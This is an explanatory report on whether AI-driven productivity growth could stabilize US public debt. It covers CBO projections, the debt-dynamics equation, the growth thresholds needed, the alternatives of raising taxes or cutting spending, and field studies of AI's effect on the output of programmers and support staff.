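# Can AI-Driven Productivity Growth Fix Public Debt? The Evidence and the Alternatives

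## The debt problem and the claim that AI can solve it

Public debt is the money a government has borrowed and not yet repaid. In the United States it now roughly equals the country's annual economic output, and Britain, France and Japan also have heavy debts. The standard remedies, higher taxes and lower spending, are unpopular with voters, so some business leaders, officials and economists look to artificial intelligence. They argue that if AI makes workers much more productive, the economy can grow faster than the debt, and some of them say nothing else will work. Others hope to solve the problem by cutting government waste or building infrastructure.

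### Debt, deficits and productivity

A government runs a deficit in any year when it spends more than it collects, and it borrows the difference. Its debt is the past borrowing it has not yet repaid. Because part of each year's spending is interest on old debt, economists also look at the primary deficit, which excludes interest. It measures how far a year's revenue falls short of paying for that year's programs.

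The gross debt of the United States passed $40 trillion in August 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Scott Bessent on the national debt* (2026). That total includes money the Treasury owes to other parts of the government, such as the Social Security trust funds. Economists mostly prefer debt held by the public, which excludes those debts. In *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026), the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a think tank that campaigns for smaller deficits, estimates that debt held by the public stood at about $32.3 trillion at the end of September.

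Dividing that figure by a year's national output, or gross domestic product (GDP), gives the debt-to-GDP ratio, currently about 100%. This ratio can fall while the debt itself keeps growing, and every proposal to "grow out of" a debt relies on this. For example, if debt and GDP both start at 100, and over a year debt rises to 104 and GDP to 106, the ratio drops to about 98%.

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. If four bakers work eight hours each and make 640 loaves, their labor productivity is 20 loaves an hour. If the owner buys a second oven and the same bakers make 800 loaves in the same hours, it rises to 25. That gain comes from capital deepening, which means more equipment for each hour of work. If one baker then finds a better order for mixing and proving, output might reach 880 loaves with the same people, hours and ovens. The extra 80 loaves come from total factor productivity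 (TFP), the part of output growth that doesn't come from more labor or capital. AI can raise labor productivity in both ways. Data centers and software are capital, and a program that finds a better baking order raises TFP.

### Where the US budget stands

The usual yardstick is the baseline from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan budget agency. It projects the budget if current law doesn't change. In February, CBO (2026) projected that debt held by the public would rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036, above the previous record of 106%, set in 1946 just after the Second World War. The ratio reaches 175% in 2056. The annual deficit grows from $1.9 trillion in 2026 to $3.1 trillion in 2036. Interest costs more than double, from $970 billion in 2025 to $2.1 trillion in 2036, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's February 2026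 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026).

| Share of GDP | 2026, projection by CBO | 2026, estimated outcome by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget | 2036, projection by CBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt held by the public | 101% | 100% | 120% |
| Spending | 23.3% | 22.9% | 24.4% |
| Revenue | 17.5% | 16.7% | 17.8% |
| Deficit | 5.8% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| of which primary deficit | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
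| of which net interest | 3.2% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

In CBO's projection, the primary deficit shrinks a little by 2036, but the total deficit grows because interest costs rise by more than the primary deficit falls. The projection already includes some gains from AI. CBO expects productivity to grow faster as firms adopt the technology, and it weighs that gain against a slowly growing workforce. AI would improve on these numbers only if it raised growth by more than CBO already assumes.

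The fiscal outlook has mostly worsened since February. The deficit for the fiscal year that ended in September was $1.99 trillion, partly because of $145 billion in tariff refunds after the Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's tariffs (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion*, 2026). Interest rates are the larger worry. CBO had expected the government to pay an average of 4.1% on ten-year bonds in 2026. By October the rate had climbed above 5%, after the war with Iran pushed up oil prices (Ma, *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%*, 2026).

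Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, asked CBO what would happen if interest rates stayed higher. His office published the answer in September under a partisan title, *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections* (2026). CBO projected that if rates rose gradually to one percentage point above the baseline, debt would reach 222% of GDP in 2056 instead of 175%, an extra $39 trillion.

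### Why the debt keeps rising

Aging and health care drive most of the growth in program spending. Social Security (the public pension system) and the federal health programs together cost 11.2% of GDP in 2025, and CBO expects them to cost 12.5% in 2036. These programs are mandatory, meaning they pay out under standing law without a yearly vote. With interest included, mandatory spending rises from 75% of the budget in 2026 to 80% in 2036, according to the House Budget Committee (2026). That leaves a smaller share for everything Congress funds year by year, from defense to research.

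Tax law has also widened the gap. CBO estimates that the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending act Republicans passed in 2025, will add $4.7 trillion to deficits through 2035. CBO expected higher tariffs to offset about $3 trillion, but the Supreme Court has since put much of that in doubt. In February, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget projected that debt would reach 131% of GDP in 2036 if the Court struck down many of the tariffs and Congress both made the act's temporary tax breaks permanent and revived expired health insurance subsidies.

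People who agree on these numbers still disagree about the cause. Romina Boccia (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, blames the growth of spending. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, told the economist Paul Krugman that Republican tax cuts were "public enemy number one", and added that Democrats had largely endorsed them. Historical averages seem to support Boccia, since projected revenue in 2036 is slightly above its 50-year average of 17.3% of GDP, while spending is far above its own average of 21.2%. But an aging population raises spending whoever governs, so tax revenue that only matches its past average will fall short. Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook* points out that the large primary deficits persist even though the projections assume nearly full employment, so a weak economy does not explain the gap.

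Rising debt also modestly slows the growth that is supposed to fix it. In the standard account, set out by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, savings that go into government bonds cannot also finance new businesses, and less private capital means slower growth in productivity and wages. The effect is gradual. CBO told Merkley that if Congress kept debt from growing faster than the economy, output after 30 years would be 1.4% larger than in the baseline.

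### The case for growing out of it

The strongest version of the argument for AI is that debt relief must come from growth, because Congress has shown little willingness to raise taxes or cut benefits on the scale required. The population is aging and immigration has fallen, so that growth cannot come from more workers and must come from higher output per hour. CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) projects that employers will add only about 45,000 jobs a month from 2031 to 2036.

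Higher output per hour would enlarge GDP, against which the debt is measured, and raise revenue faster than GDP, because rising incomes push people into higher tax brackets. Spending depends mostly on the number of old people. Stephan Bales (2026), in *The silent wager*, a study for the German state development bank KfW, concludes that this combination could lower the debt ratio without austerity. The economists Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron estimate that revenue rises as GDP to the power of 1.07, so an economy 10% larger would yield about 10.7% more revenue.

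AI is the one technology in sight that might raise productivity enough. In *AI May Be the US Economy's Only Hope*, Allison Schrager of the conservative Manhattan Institute writes that "there is only one hope", a sudden jump in productivity, and then asks how likely that is.

Elon Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's campaign to cut federal spending. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why the cuts had mattered if, as Musk predicts, AI and robots will soon bring double-digit growth. Musk answered that the cuts were meant to buy time. He said AI and robots were "the only thing that could solve the national debt", and that without them the country was "1000% going to go bankrupt". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has made a more optimistic version of the claim: "The budget may balance without us doing anything."

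Both men sell the product they are recommending, which is a reason to check the claim but not to dismiss it. Musk's word "bankrupt" is misleading because the United States borrows in its own currency, which makes an outright default unlikely. High inflation or a spiral of rising interest costs is the more realistic danger. Musk has also predicted that AI will cause prices to fall, but Fortune observed that falling prices would increase the real burden of the existing debt.

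Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues more broadly for growth through AI, deregulation and tax breaks for new factories. At a meeting of G20 finance ministers in August, he said the only escape for a world full of debt was "to grow our way out of this", as Kitco (2026) reported. In Texas the next month, he said 3% growth would be enough.

That figure is also the official assumption. In the economic chapter of its 2027 budget, the White House (2026) forecast average growth of 3.0% a year after inflation from 2026 to 2036. CBO and the Federal Reserve expected about 1.8%, and a panel of private forecasters about 1.9%. After ten years, an economy growing at 3.0% is about 12% larger than one growing at 1.8%. Whether the budget looks sustainable also depends on which forecast is used. In a comparison by the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, debt in 2036 under the president's proposals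 is 94% of GDP on the administration's economic assumptions and 121% on CBO's.

Hardly any of the improvement comes from the budget's proposals. According to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *An Overview of the President's FY 2027 Budget*, debt already falls to 95% of GDP in the administration's own baseline, before any new tax or spending measures. The administration replies that its forecast assumes deregulation, cheap energy and a revival of manufacturing, while CBO must assume that current law stays in place. That explains why its growth forecast is higher than CBO's, but not why those policies would add more than a percentage point to growth every year for a decade.

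The White House also assumed that the ten-year interest rate would average 3.7% in 2026 and fall to 3.3% by 2030, but actual rates have already diverged from this forecast. The administration estimates that interest rates one point higher throughout would add $3.8 trillion to deficits through 2036, while growth one point lower each year would add $4.3 trillion. Higher-than-expected interest rates could therefore offset most of the budget gains from an extra point of growth.

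Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, is a more cautious supporter of this claim than Musk or Bessent. According to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), a summary of a January interview, he expects AI to add only half a percentage point a year to growth because government, universities, nonprofits and health care are slow to change. In April, he shared the study by Lustig, Kung and Paron in a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Will AI save the U.S. fiscal situation?* (2026), and called its results very important. In that study, half a point of extra growth stabilizes the debt near 124% of GDP, whereas in CBO's baseline it reaches 172% by 2055.

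Together, the two statements suggest that AI could stop the debt ratio from rising, but at a level above today's. Yet in the January interview Cowen predicted that Washington would shrink the debt through inflation of around 7% over the coming decade, with AI as the only real counterweight. He does not seem confident that AI alone will solve the debt problem.

The best-known skeptics accept that AI will help but dispute how much. Jessica Riedl (2026), in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*, estimates that a productivity boom like the one in the late 1990s would remove only about an eighth of the deficit in 2036, once its side effects are counted. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget calls the administration's growth assumption too optimistic. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab, a research center that models federal policy, told Fortune (2026)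 that AI is unlikely to be a "free, infinite money tree".

### What has to go right

To fix the budget, AI has to raise output per hour across the economy, including in the hospitals, schools and government offices that Cowen expects to lag. Large gains at a few software firms would not be enough. The economy-wide gain also has to be large and come soon. About a third of the debt held by the public, more than $10 trillion, falls due within twelve months, as Ma reported, and the Treasury must refinance it at today's higher rates. The Social Security retirement fund runs out of money in 2032, and the law then calls for benefit cuts averaging 28% unless Congress finds the money elsewhere. If productivity growth doesn't arrive until the 2040s, the debt would be much larger by then.

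Even if AI raises productivity, the gain may not lower the debt. Modeling by the Yale Budget Lab, which Axios described in *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), suggests that an AI boom would shift income away from wages, which the United States taxes at relatively high rates. Interest rates may rise as companies borrow to build data centers. Congress may also spend the windfall or use it for tax cuts before any of it lowers the debt.

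## How much growth, or how much deficit reduction, would stabilize the debt

Estimates of how fast the US economy must grow to stop the debt ratio from rising range from about 3% to about 6% a year. They all use the debt-dynamics equation, which also gives the size of the tax increases or spending cuts that would stabilize the ratio without extra growth.

### The debt-dynamics equation

At the end of a year the government owes what it owed a year earlier, plus interest on that debt, plus the year's primary deficit. If r is the average interest rate on the debt, the old debt grows by a factor of 1 + r. If g is the growth rate of GDP, the economy grows by a factor of 1 + g. Dividing debt by GDP gives:

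d(t) = d(t−1) × (1 + r) / (1 + g) − p(t)

Here d(t) is the debt-to-GDP ratio at the end of year t, and d(t−1) is the ratio a year earlier. The primary balance as a share of GDP, p(t), is positive when revenue exceeds non-interest spending. The United States runs a primary deficit, so its p is negative, and subtracting it raises the debt ratio. The two rates must either both include inflation (nominal rates) or both exclude it (real rates).

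Suppose GDP and debt both start at 100. The government pays 3.4% interest, which was CBO's figure for the average rate in 2025 according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, a group that campaigns for lower deficits. It also runs a primary deficit of 2.6, so debt rises by 6 over the year, to 106. If nominal GDP grows by 4%, the debt-to-GDP ratio rises to about 101.9%. Nominal GDP has to grow by 6% to keep the ratio at 100%. With inflation at 2%, that means real growth of roughly 4%, more than twice the 1.8% a year that CBO projects.

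The gap between the interest rate (r) and the growth rate (g) determines how existing debt changes relative to GDP. If both are 4%, interest adds to the debt as fast as the economy grows, so the debt ratio rises each year by the amount of the primary deficit. If growth is faster than the interest rate, the existing debt shrinks relative to GDP, and the government can run a small primary deficit indefinitely without raising the ratio. With 4% growth and 3.4% interest, that deficit is about 0.6% of GDP, well below 2.6%. If the interest rate is higher than growth, the government needs a primary surplus to keep the ratio stable.

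The larger the debt, the more a gap between interest rates and growth moves the debt-to-GDP ratio, in either direction. When the interest rate exceeds the growth rate by one percentage point, the gap adds about one point a year to the ratio if debt is 100% of GDP, and about 1.7 points if it is 175%. *Why the National Debt Matters More Than It Used To* (Kogan and Bernstein, Center for American Progress) describes how this can become a spiral, since a rising debt ratio pushes up interest rates and slows growth. CBO's model adds 0.02 percentage points to long-term interest rates for each one-point increase in the ratio.

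For more than a decade after the 2008 financial crisis, interest rates were well below growth, which made a large debt look cheap. But in CBO's baseline, the average interest rate on the debt overtakes nominal growth in 2031 and is 0.63 percentage points above it by 2056, according to Brookings. Even so, most of the projected increase in debt comes from persistent primary deficits rather than rising rates. When Brookings held the average rate at its 2027 level, debt still reached 152% of GDP in 2056, against 175% in the baseline.

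The usual precedent for growing out of debt is the period after the Second World War, when fast economic growth was one of several things that reduced debt relative to GDP. The government also ran primary surpluses for much of the period, the Federal Reserve held interest rates down until 1951, and bursts of unexpected inflation eroded the real value of old bonds.

### How much growth would be enough

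The worked example covers a single year and holds the deficit at 6% whatever the growth rate. Over a decade, faster growth also shrinks the deficit by raising revenue. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Don't Count on Growth to Fix the Debt* (September 2026) gives the average real growth needed for three goals. In its alternative scenario, Congress makes temporary tax and spending measures permanent and some tariffs disappear.

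| Goal | Real growth needed, current law | Real growth needed, alternative scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Hold debt at 100% of GDP | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Cut the deficit to 3% of GDP by 2036 | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| Balance the budget | 7.2% | 7.8% |

A rule of thumb from the same analysis is that each extra tenth of a point of annual growth lowers debt in 2036 by 1.6% of GDP. The Committee projects debt of 122% of GDP in that year, so removing the 22-point rise takes about 1.4 points of extra growth. Added to the projected 1.8%, that gives 3.2%, close to the lowest published threshold.

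Bessent's claim that 3% growth would be enough is therefore nearly right as arithmetic. Steil and Schuster (2026), writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in *Can We "Grow Our Way" Out of Debt?*, also find that 3% growth roughly stabilizes the ratio. They doubt the country can grow that fast, since growth has reached 3% in only five calendar years since 2000. The Committee finds that the economy has not had two such years in a row in the past two decades.

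The University of Michigan economist Justin Wolfers (2026) calculates a far higher number, 6%, in *Can America Grow Its Way Out of Debt?* Debt is about equal to GDP, so he reasons that growth must at least match the real interest rate plus the primary deficit, and he puts each at 3%. The summary of his podcast episode *Could the AI Boom Solve America's Debt Problem?* (2026) confirms that the 6% is after inflation. Raw Story's *Bessent's 'irrelevant' scheme to save economy has 'basically no chance' of success* (2026) reported that he called Bessent "technically right, but practically irrelevant", since growth stayed below 4.5% even in the best postwar decade.

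Part of the difference is the interest rate. Wolfers himself describes an interest bill of a bit above $1 trillion on a debt of about $32 trillion, so the government now pays a nominal rate of just over 3%. At 2% inflation, the real rate on the existing debt is about 1.4%, and his formula would then call for 4.4% real growth instead of 6%.

The rest of the difference comes from the primary deficit. Wolfers holds it at 3% of GDP however fast the economy grows. In CBO's baseline it averages 2.1% over the next ten years, and faster growth would reduce it further.

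Wolfers's 3% real rate is still a reasonable warning. Ten-year bonds paid more than 5% in October, or close to 3% after inflation. If yields stay there, the average rate on the debt will drift toward that level as old bonds mature. But 6% growth describes a bad case, and the 3.3% threshold is a better guide to what AI has to achieve. In *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* (2026), Wolfers offers to bet a million dollars at even money that growth won't average 6% over the next decade. He would probably win, but the debt could still stabilize with slower growth.

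How much growth is needed depends as much on the debt target as on the model. The Committee's target of returning debt to 100% of GDP in 2036 is demanding. Brookings cites a CBO estimate that an extra half point of TFP growth a year would lower debt in 2055 by 43% of GDP. Subtracting that from the current projection leaves about 129%, close to the 124% that Lustig, Kung and Paron found for half a point of extra growth.

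Any boost to growth also has to last. Suppose the bakery from the first section adopts an AI scheduling system that lifts output from 25 loaves an hour to 30. Productivity grows by 20% that year, but if the bakers keep making 30 loaves an hour, it doesn't grow the next year, even though they still use the system. The Center for American Progress argues that AI could raise the level of output in this way without permanently raising its growth rate. The debt ratio would then level off for a while and start climbing again once growth returned to normal.

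### Fewer new workers, so more from each hour

Output equals hours worked times output per hour, so GDP growth roughly equals growth in hours plus growth in labor productivity. The U.S. economy often grew by more than 3% a year in the past because both hours and productivity were rising, but hours are barely growing today.

Murray and Vidangos (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth*, split potential growth into these parts. Potential growth is the rate the economy can sustain when labor and capital are in normal use. The note counts workers instead of hours, but the pattern is the same. The table shows four years from the Federal Reserve data behind the note.

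| Year | Growth in number of workers | Growth in output per worker | Potential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| 1975 | 2.7% | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| 1999 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| 2026 | about 0% | just under 1.5% | just under 1.5% |

In 1975 the economy's potential output grew by more than 3%, and almost none of that growth came from productivity. The baby boomers were reaching working age, and women were taking paid jobs in large numbers. The rising share of adults working or looking for work added 0.7 points to labor force growth that year. In 2026 that share is falling because the boomers are retiring, which subtracts 0.1 points.

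Immigration used to fill much of the gap. CBO's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) estimates that net immigration fell to 410,000 people in 2025, compared with an average of 1.1 million a year from 1990 to 2021. Dallas Fed researchers estimate that 548,000 more unauthorized immigrants left the country than entered last year, according to Axios' *The labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026). The number of new jobs needed each month to keep unemployment steady has fallen from about 165,000 in late 2023 to almost none at the end of 2026.

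CBO projects that net immigration will recover somewhat, rising steadily through 2030 and averaging 1.2 million a year from 2037. It also projects that deaths will outnumber births from 2030, so without immigration the population would begin to shrink that year. The Economic Policy Institute's *U.S.-born labor force will shrink over the next decade*, drawing on CBO's 2025 figures, finds that the number of US-born people aged 20 to 64 will fall every year over the decade.

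The cost of Social Security and Medicare, the federal health program for older Americans, will also fall on relatively fewer workers. There are now 2.7 people aged 25 to 64 for every person aged 65 or older, and CBO projects 2.2 in three decades. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's summary of CBO's February figures, recent changes in immigration policy alone add $0.5 trillion to deficits through 2035.

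Nearly all of this growth would have to come from productivity. CBO projects that the population will grow 0.3% a year over the next decade. If the workforce grows at about the same pace, output per worker must rise about 3% a year for total growth to reach 3.3%. That would mean matching the best years of the 1960s and the dot-com boom for ten years in a row.

The Committee estimates that TFP would have to grow by about 2.5% a year over the next decade to reach the growth target. TFP growth averaged 1.0% a year over the last two decades. Its fastest ten-year stretch since the war was 1959 to 1968, when it averaged 1.9% while the country was completing its highways and the spread of electric power and household appliances was nearly done. AI could deliver the target growth with somewhat slower TFP growth if companies also invested far more than usual in data centers and software, because capital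 deepening also raises output per hour.

AI adds 0.1 percentage points to annual growth in CBO's forecast, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026). Reaching 3.3% growth would take another 1.5 points, 15 times that gain.

These thresholds are approximate. According to Brookings, CBO found that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower each year, debt would be higher by 2.5% of GDP after ten years. A similar shortfall in labor force growth would add only 1.2% of GDP. If faster productivity growth reduces debt by as much as slower growth raises it, about 0.8 points of extra growth a year would cancel the 20-point rise in CBO's baseline, which is a much easier target than the Committee's. This calculation is rough because CBO tested small changes against its 2025 projections. Even 0.8 points is eight times the boost CBO expects from AI.

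### Raising taxes or cutting spending instead

If r and g stay the same in the equation, the primary balance has to change. The country in the worked example could run a primary deficit of 0.6% of GDP and keep its debt ratio stable, but its deficit was 2.6%, so it needed savings of 2% of GDP a year. Brookings, which allows for interest rates rising above growth, calculates that permanent savings of 2.33% of GDP starting in 2027 would bring the ratio back to 99% in 2056. In today's economy that is $707 billion a year. The Center for American Progress puts the gap higher, at 2.6% of GDP, or $840 billion, because it assumes that Congress will extend temporary tax cuts and that most of the new tariff revenue will vanish.

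The table below lists some ways to raise the money. The ten-year amounts can be compared with the savings needed to bring the deficit down to 3% of GDP by 2036. In *Democrats Have Options to Meet Fiscal Goals*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, Shuppy and Moller (2026) estimate those savings at $8.2 trillion over ten years on CBO's baseline, or $10 trillion if much of the tariff revenue is lost.

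| Change | Effect on the budget | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Collect 27% more income tax | $707 billion a year, the whole gap | Brookings |
| Repeal all tax provisions of the 2025 One Big Beautiful Bill Act | $4.9 trillion over ten years | Shuppy and Moller |
| Repeal only the act's tax benefits that mainly help wealthy households | $3.4 trillion over ten years | Shuppy and Moller |
| Cut non-interest spending other than Social Security and Medicare by 20% | $707 billion a year, the whole gap | Brookings |
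| Limit Social Security benefits to the program's revenue, an average cut of 28% | Debt $3.4 trillion lower in 2036 | CBO |
| Spare Social Security, health programs, food aid, veterans and defense, and cut the rest by 57% | $840 billion a year, the whole gap | Center for American Progress |

Only an across-the-board tax rise or a very deep spending cut would close the gap in one step, so most serious proposals combine several smaller measures. Steil and Schuster would introduce a value-added tax (a sales tax collected at each stage of production) with rebates for poorer households, slow the growth of Social Security benefits for high earners, and stop overpaying Medicare insurers and clinics. These measures would save about $250 billion a year, roughly a third of what Brookings says is necessary. They suggest that the proposals would be politically unpopular.

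Shuppy and Moller get about a third of their savings from repealing the tax benefits for wealthy households and 57% from making Social Security's retirement fund solvent. Another 15% comes from faster growth due to AI. Under the Committee's rule of thumb, a modest boom would contribute a similar share. If AI adds the half point a year to growth that Tyler Cowen expects, deficits would fall by about $1.1 trillion over the decade, or 11% to 13% of the savings Shuppy and Moller call for.

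Critics of deficit reduction object on economic as well as political grounds. A sudden tax rise or spending cut of this size would slow the economy, which lowers g and undoes part of the gain. The Center for American Progress warns that Congress may act only after interest rates spike, which would be the worst time to do it. Kogan and Bernstein also object to who would pay. They estimate that letting the debt keep rising will leave average wages 3.4% lower in 2055 than otherwise. But ending Medicaid coverage to avoid that loss would leave a typical enrollee worse off, because they would lose insurance worth about $7,900 a year.

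CBO expects that limiting Social Security benefits to what the program's revenue can cover would cause turmoil at first, but that output would be 1% higher by 2036 because the government would borrow less and people would work and save more. That estimate of total output does not reflect the losses of retirees who depend on their benefits.

Congress did something comparable in the 1990s, when it passed three deficit-reduction laws that saved 2.9% of GDP over the decade, according to Shuppy and Moller, who put the equivalent today at $11.6 trillion. It had help from a stock market boom, faster productivity growth and the end of the Cold War, which allowed it to cut defense spending. Lawmakers were also more willing to act. Kogan and Bernstein cite research showing that they used to respond to worse deficit forecasts with at least modest savings, but have not done so since the surpluses at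 the end of that decade.

The economists Danny Yagan and Alan Auerbach have proposed a gentler target for a Congress like the current one, which is to be 95% sure that debt stays below 250% of GDP for the next hundred years. They estimate that this would take savings of 0.3% of GDP in the near term, rising to 1.7% by 2036. Even that path depends on starting soon. Shuppy and Moller estimate that waiting two more years would add about $3.5 trillion to the savings needed to reach a 3% deficit.

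## What AI does to the output of individual workers

To stabilize the US debt through growth alone, output per worker would have to grow about 3% a year for a decade. Researchers have measured AI's effect on workers' output in call centers, software teams and laboratories. The main field studies of programmers found effects ranging from a 19% slowdown with early-2025 tools to a gain of about a quarter with 2026 tools. Across the US workforce, AI was saving about 1.6% of working hours in August 2025, by workers' own estimates.

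### How researchers measure the effect

In a randomized trial, researchers decide at random who may use a tool, or on which tasks. This makes the two groups alike in other respects, so a difference in their results probably comes from the tool. Such trials are slow, and companies have often replaced the tool by the time the results appear.

A staggered rollout is easier to arrange. A company gives the tool to some teams months before others, and researchers compare the early teams with those still waiting. The comparison is fair if the company picks the order at random. If managers start with their most eager teams, part of the difference may come from the teams rather than the tool.

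The cheapest way to measure AI's effect on workers' output is to ask them how much time it saves, but they have to guess how long the same work would have taken without it.

Studies also differ in whether they measure time saved, output or value. Suppose a baker uses AI to plan the day's orders and saves an hour. If she uses that hour to bake 20 more loaves, the bakery's output rises by 20, but if customers buy only five of them, only those five add value. Value matters most for the debt because GDP is closer to it than to output or time saved, but it is also the hardest to measure. Most software studies count pull requests, which are packages of code changes that programmers submit for colleagues to review and merge into a product. A programmer can raise that count just by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

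### The first trials, from 2020 to 2023

The best-known early study is *Generative AI at Work* by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. It followed a software company that gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The assistant, built on an early OpenAI GPT model, suggested replies during customer chats. The 2023 version of the study covered 5,179 workers, according to the literature review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023).

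Workers with the AI assistant resolved about 14% more problems per hour. The newest and least skilled improved by about a third, while the most skilled gained little. The researchers think the assistant spread the best workers' habits to everyone else. Customer satisfaction barely changed on average, so the extra speed did not seem to make the service worse. The assistant was introduced in stages without random assignment, so the evidence is weaker than that from a randomized trial.

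*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined randomized trials at three companies, with 4,867 developers in the final sample. The tool was the 2022–23 version of GitHub Copilot, which autocompleted code. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week. The ranges in the table are about two standard errors either side of each estimate.

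| Company | Trial period | Developers enrolled | Change in completed pull requests | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | 1,746 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | 320 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | September to October 2023 | 3,054 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| All three combined | | 5,120 | +26% | +6% to +46% |

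Only the Microsoft trial would count as evidence by itself. Even large trials gave imprecise results because most developers complete no pull request in a typical week, and because the companies soon gave the tool to everyone. Accenture also ran an earlier trial, which it abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. Including a rough estimate from that trial lowers the combined gain to 21%.

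The gain in the company trials was much smaller than in the laboratory. In an experiment that Sida Peng and colleagues published in 2023, programmers wrote a simple web server, and those with Copilot took less than half as long as those without it. Real jobs include work that Copilot could not do, such as meetings and design. Between 30% and 40% of the developers in the trials never tried the tool, though it was free and ran inside software they already used.

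### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran a stricter trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who maintain large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, nobody could look more productive by splitting work into smaller tasks. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were then among the best models.

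In one trial, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI allowed, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also lost more time on the tasks they knew best, where they had unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked.

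The programmers also wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the expected length of a task, when they could use AI. A researcher who counted lines would have concluded that AI made them much more productive, which is a reason to be careful with any result based on the amount of code.

Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing from 16 experts working on code they knew very well, and they expected better tools to change the result. The trial is still the clearest evidence that workers can misjudge whether AI speeds them up.

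### Trials and rollouts with newer tools

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when programmers had started using agents, which are programs that carry out a whole task by themselves, such as finding and fixing a bug, instead of suggesting the next line. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new recruits 4% faster, but both ranges of uncertainty include zero (METR, 2026). The blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, and of 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

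These numbers are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the experiment, which had cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted leaving out tasks that take an AI two hours and a person twenty. The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR is now redesigning it.

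The largest recent study of agents, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), examined a rollout at Microsoft, where engineers began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026. It used the output of engineers who used neither tool to estimate how many pull requests the new users would have merged without the agents. The new users merged 24% more than that estimate, with a range from 15% to 34%. The gain lasted through the four months of the study, whereas the gains from an earlier coding tool had faded within three.

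Microsoft's engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24% comes on top of whatever those had added. But the engineers chose whether to use the agents, and those who did may have had busier months ahead. Murphy-Hill and colleagues checked for this by repeating the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, and found no effect, as expected if the method is sound. They work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two agents, and they acknowledge that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers.

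More code also means more work for the people who check it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and failures per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output.

The numbers are far larger at AI companies. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if each line of code is as good as it used to be. Kwa (2026) calls this a personal opinion and says colleagues disagree. Epoch AI, a research institute, examined the public code of OpenAI's agent Codex and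 found that, on a small but growing share of working days, one contributor produced what would take an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. These time estimates are rough because AI models made them.

### Why some workers gain more than others

Early assistants helped beginners most because they supplied what beginners lacked. At Microsoft, Copilot raised the output of recently hired developers by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, and that of longer-serving developers by 8% to 13%, though the samples were too small to be sure the difference was real. A good assistant adds little for someone who already knows the answer, and it can get in the way. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found evidence that AI disrupted the best workers' routines.

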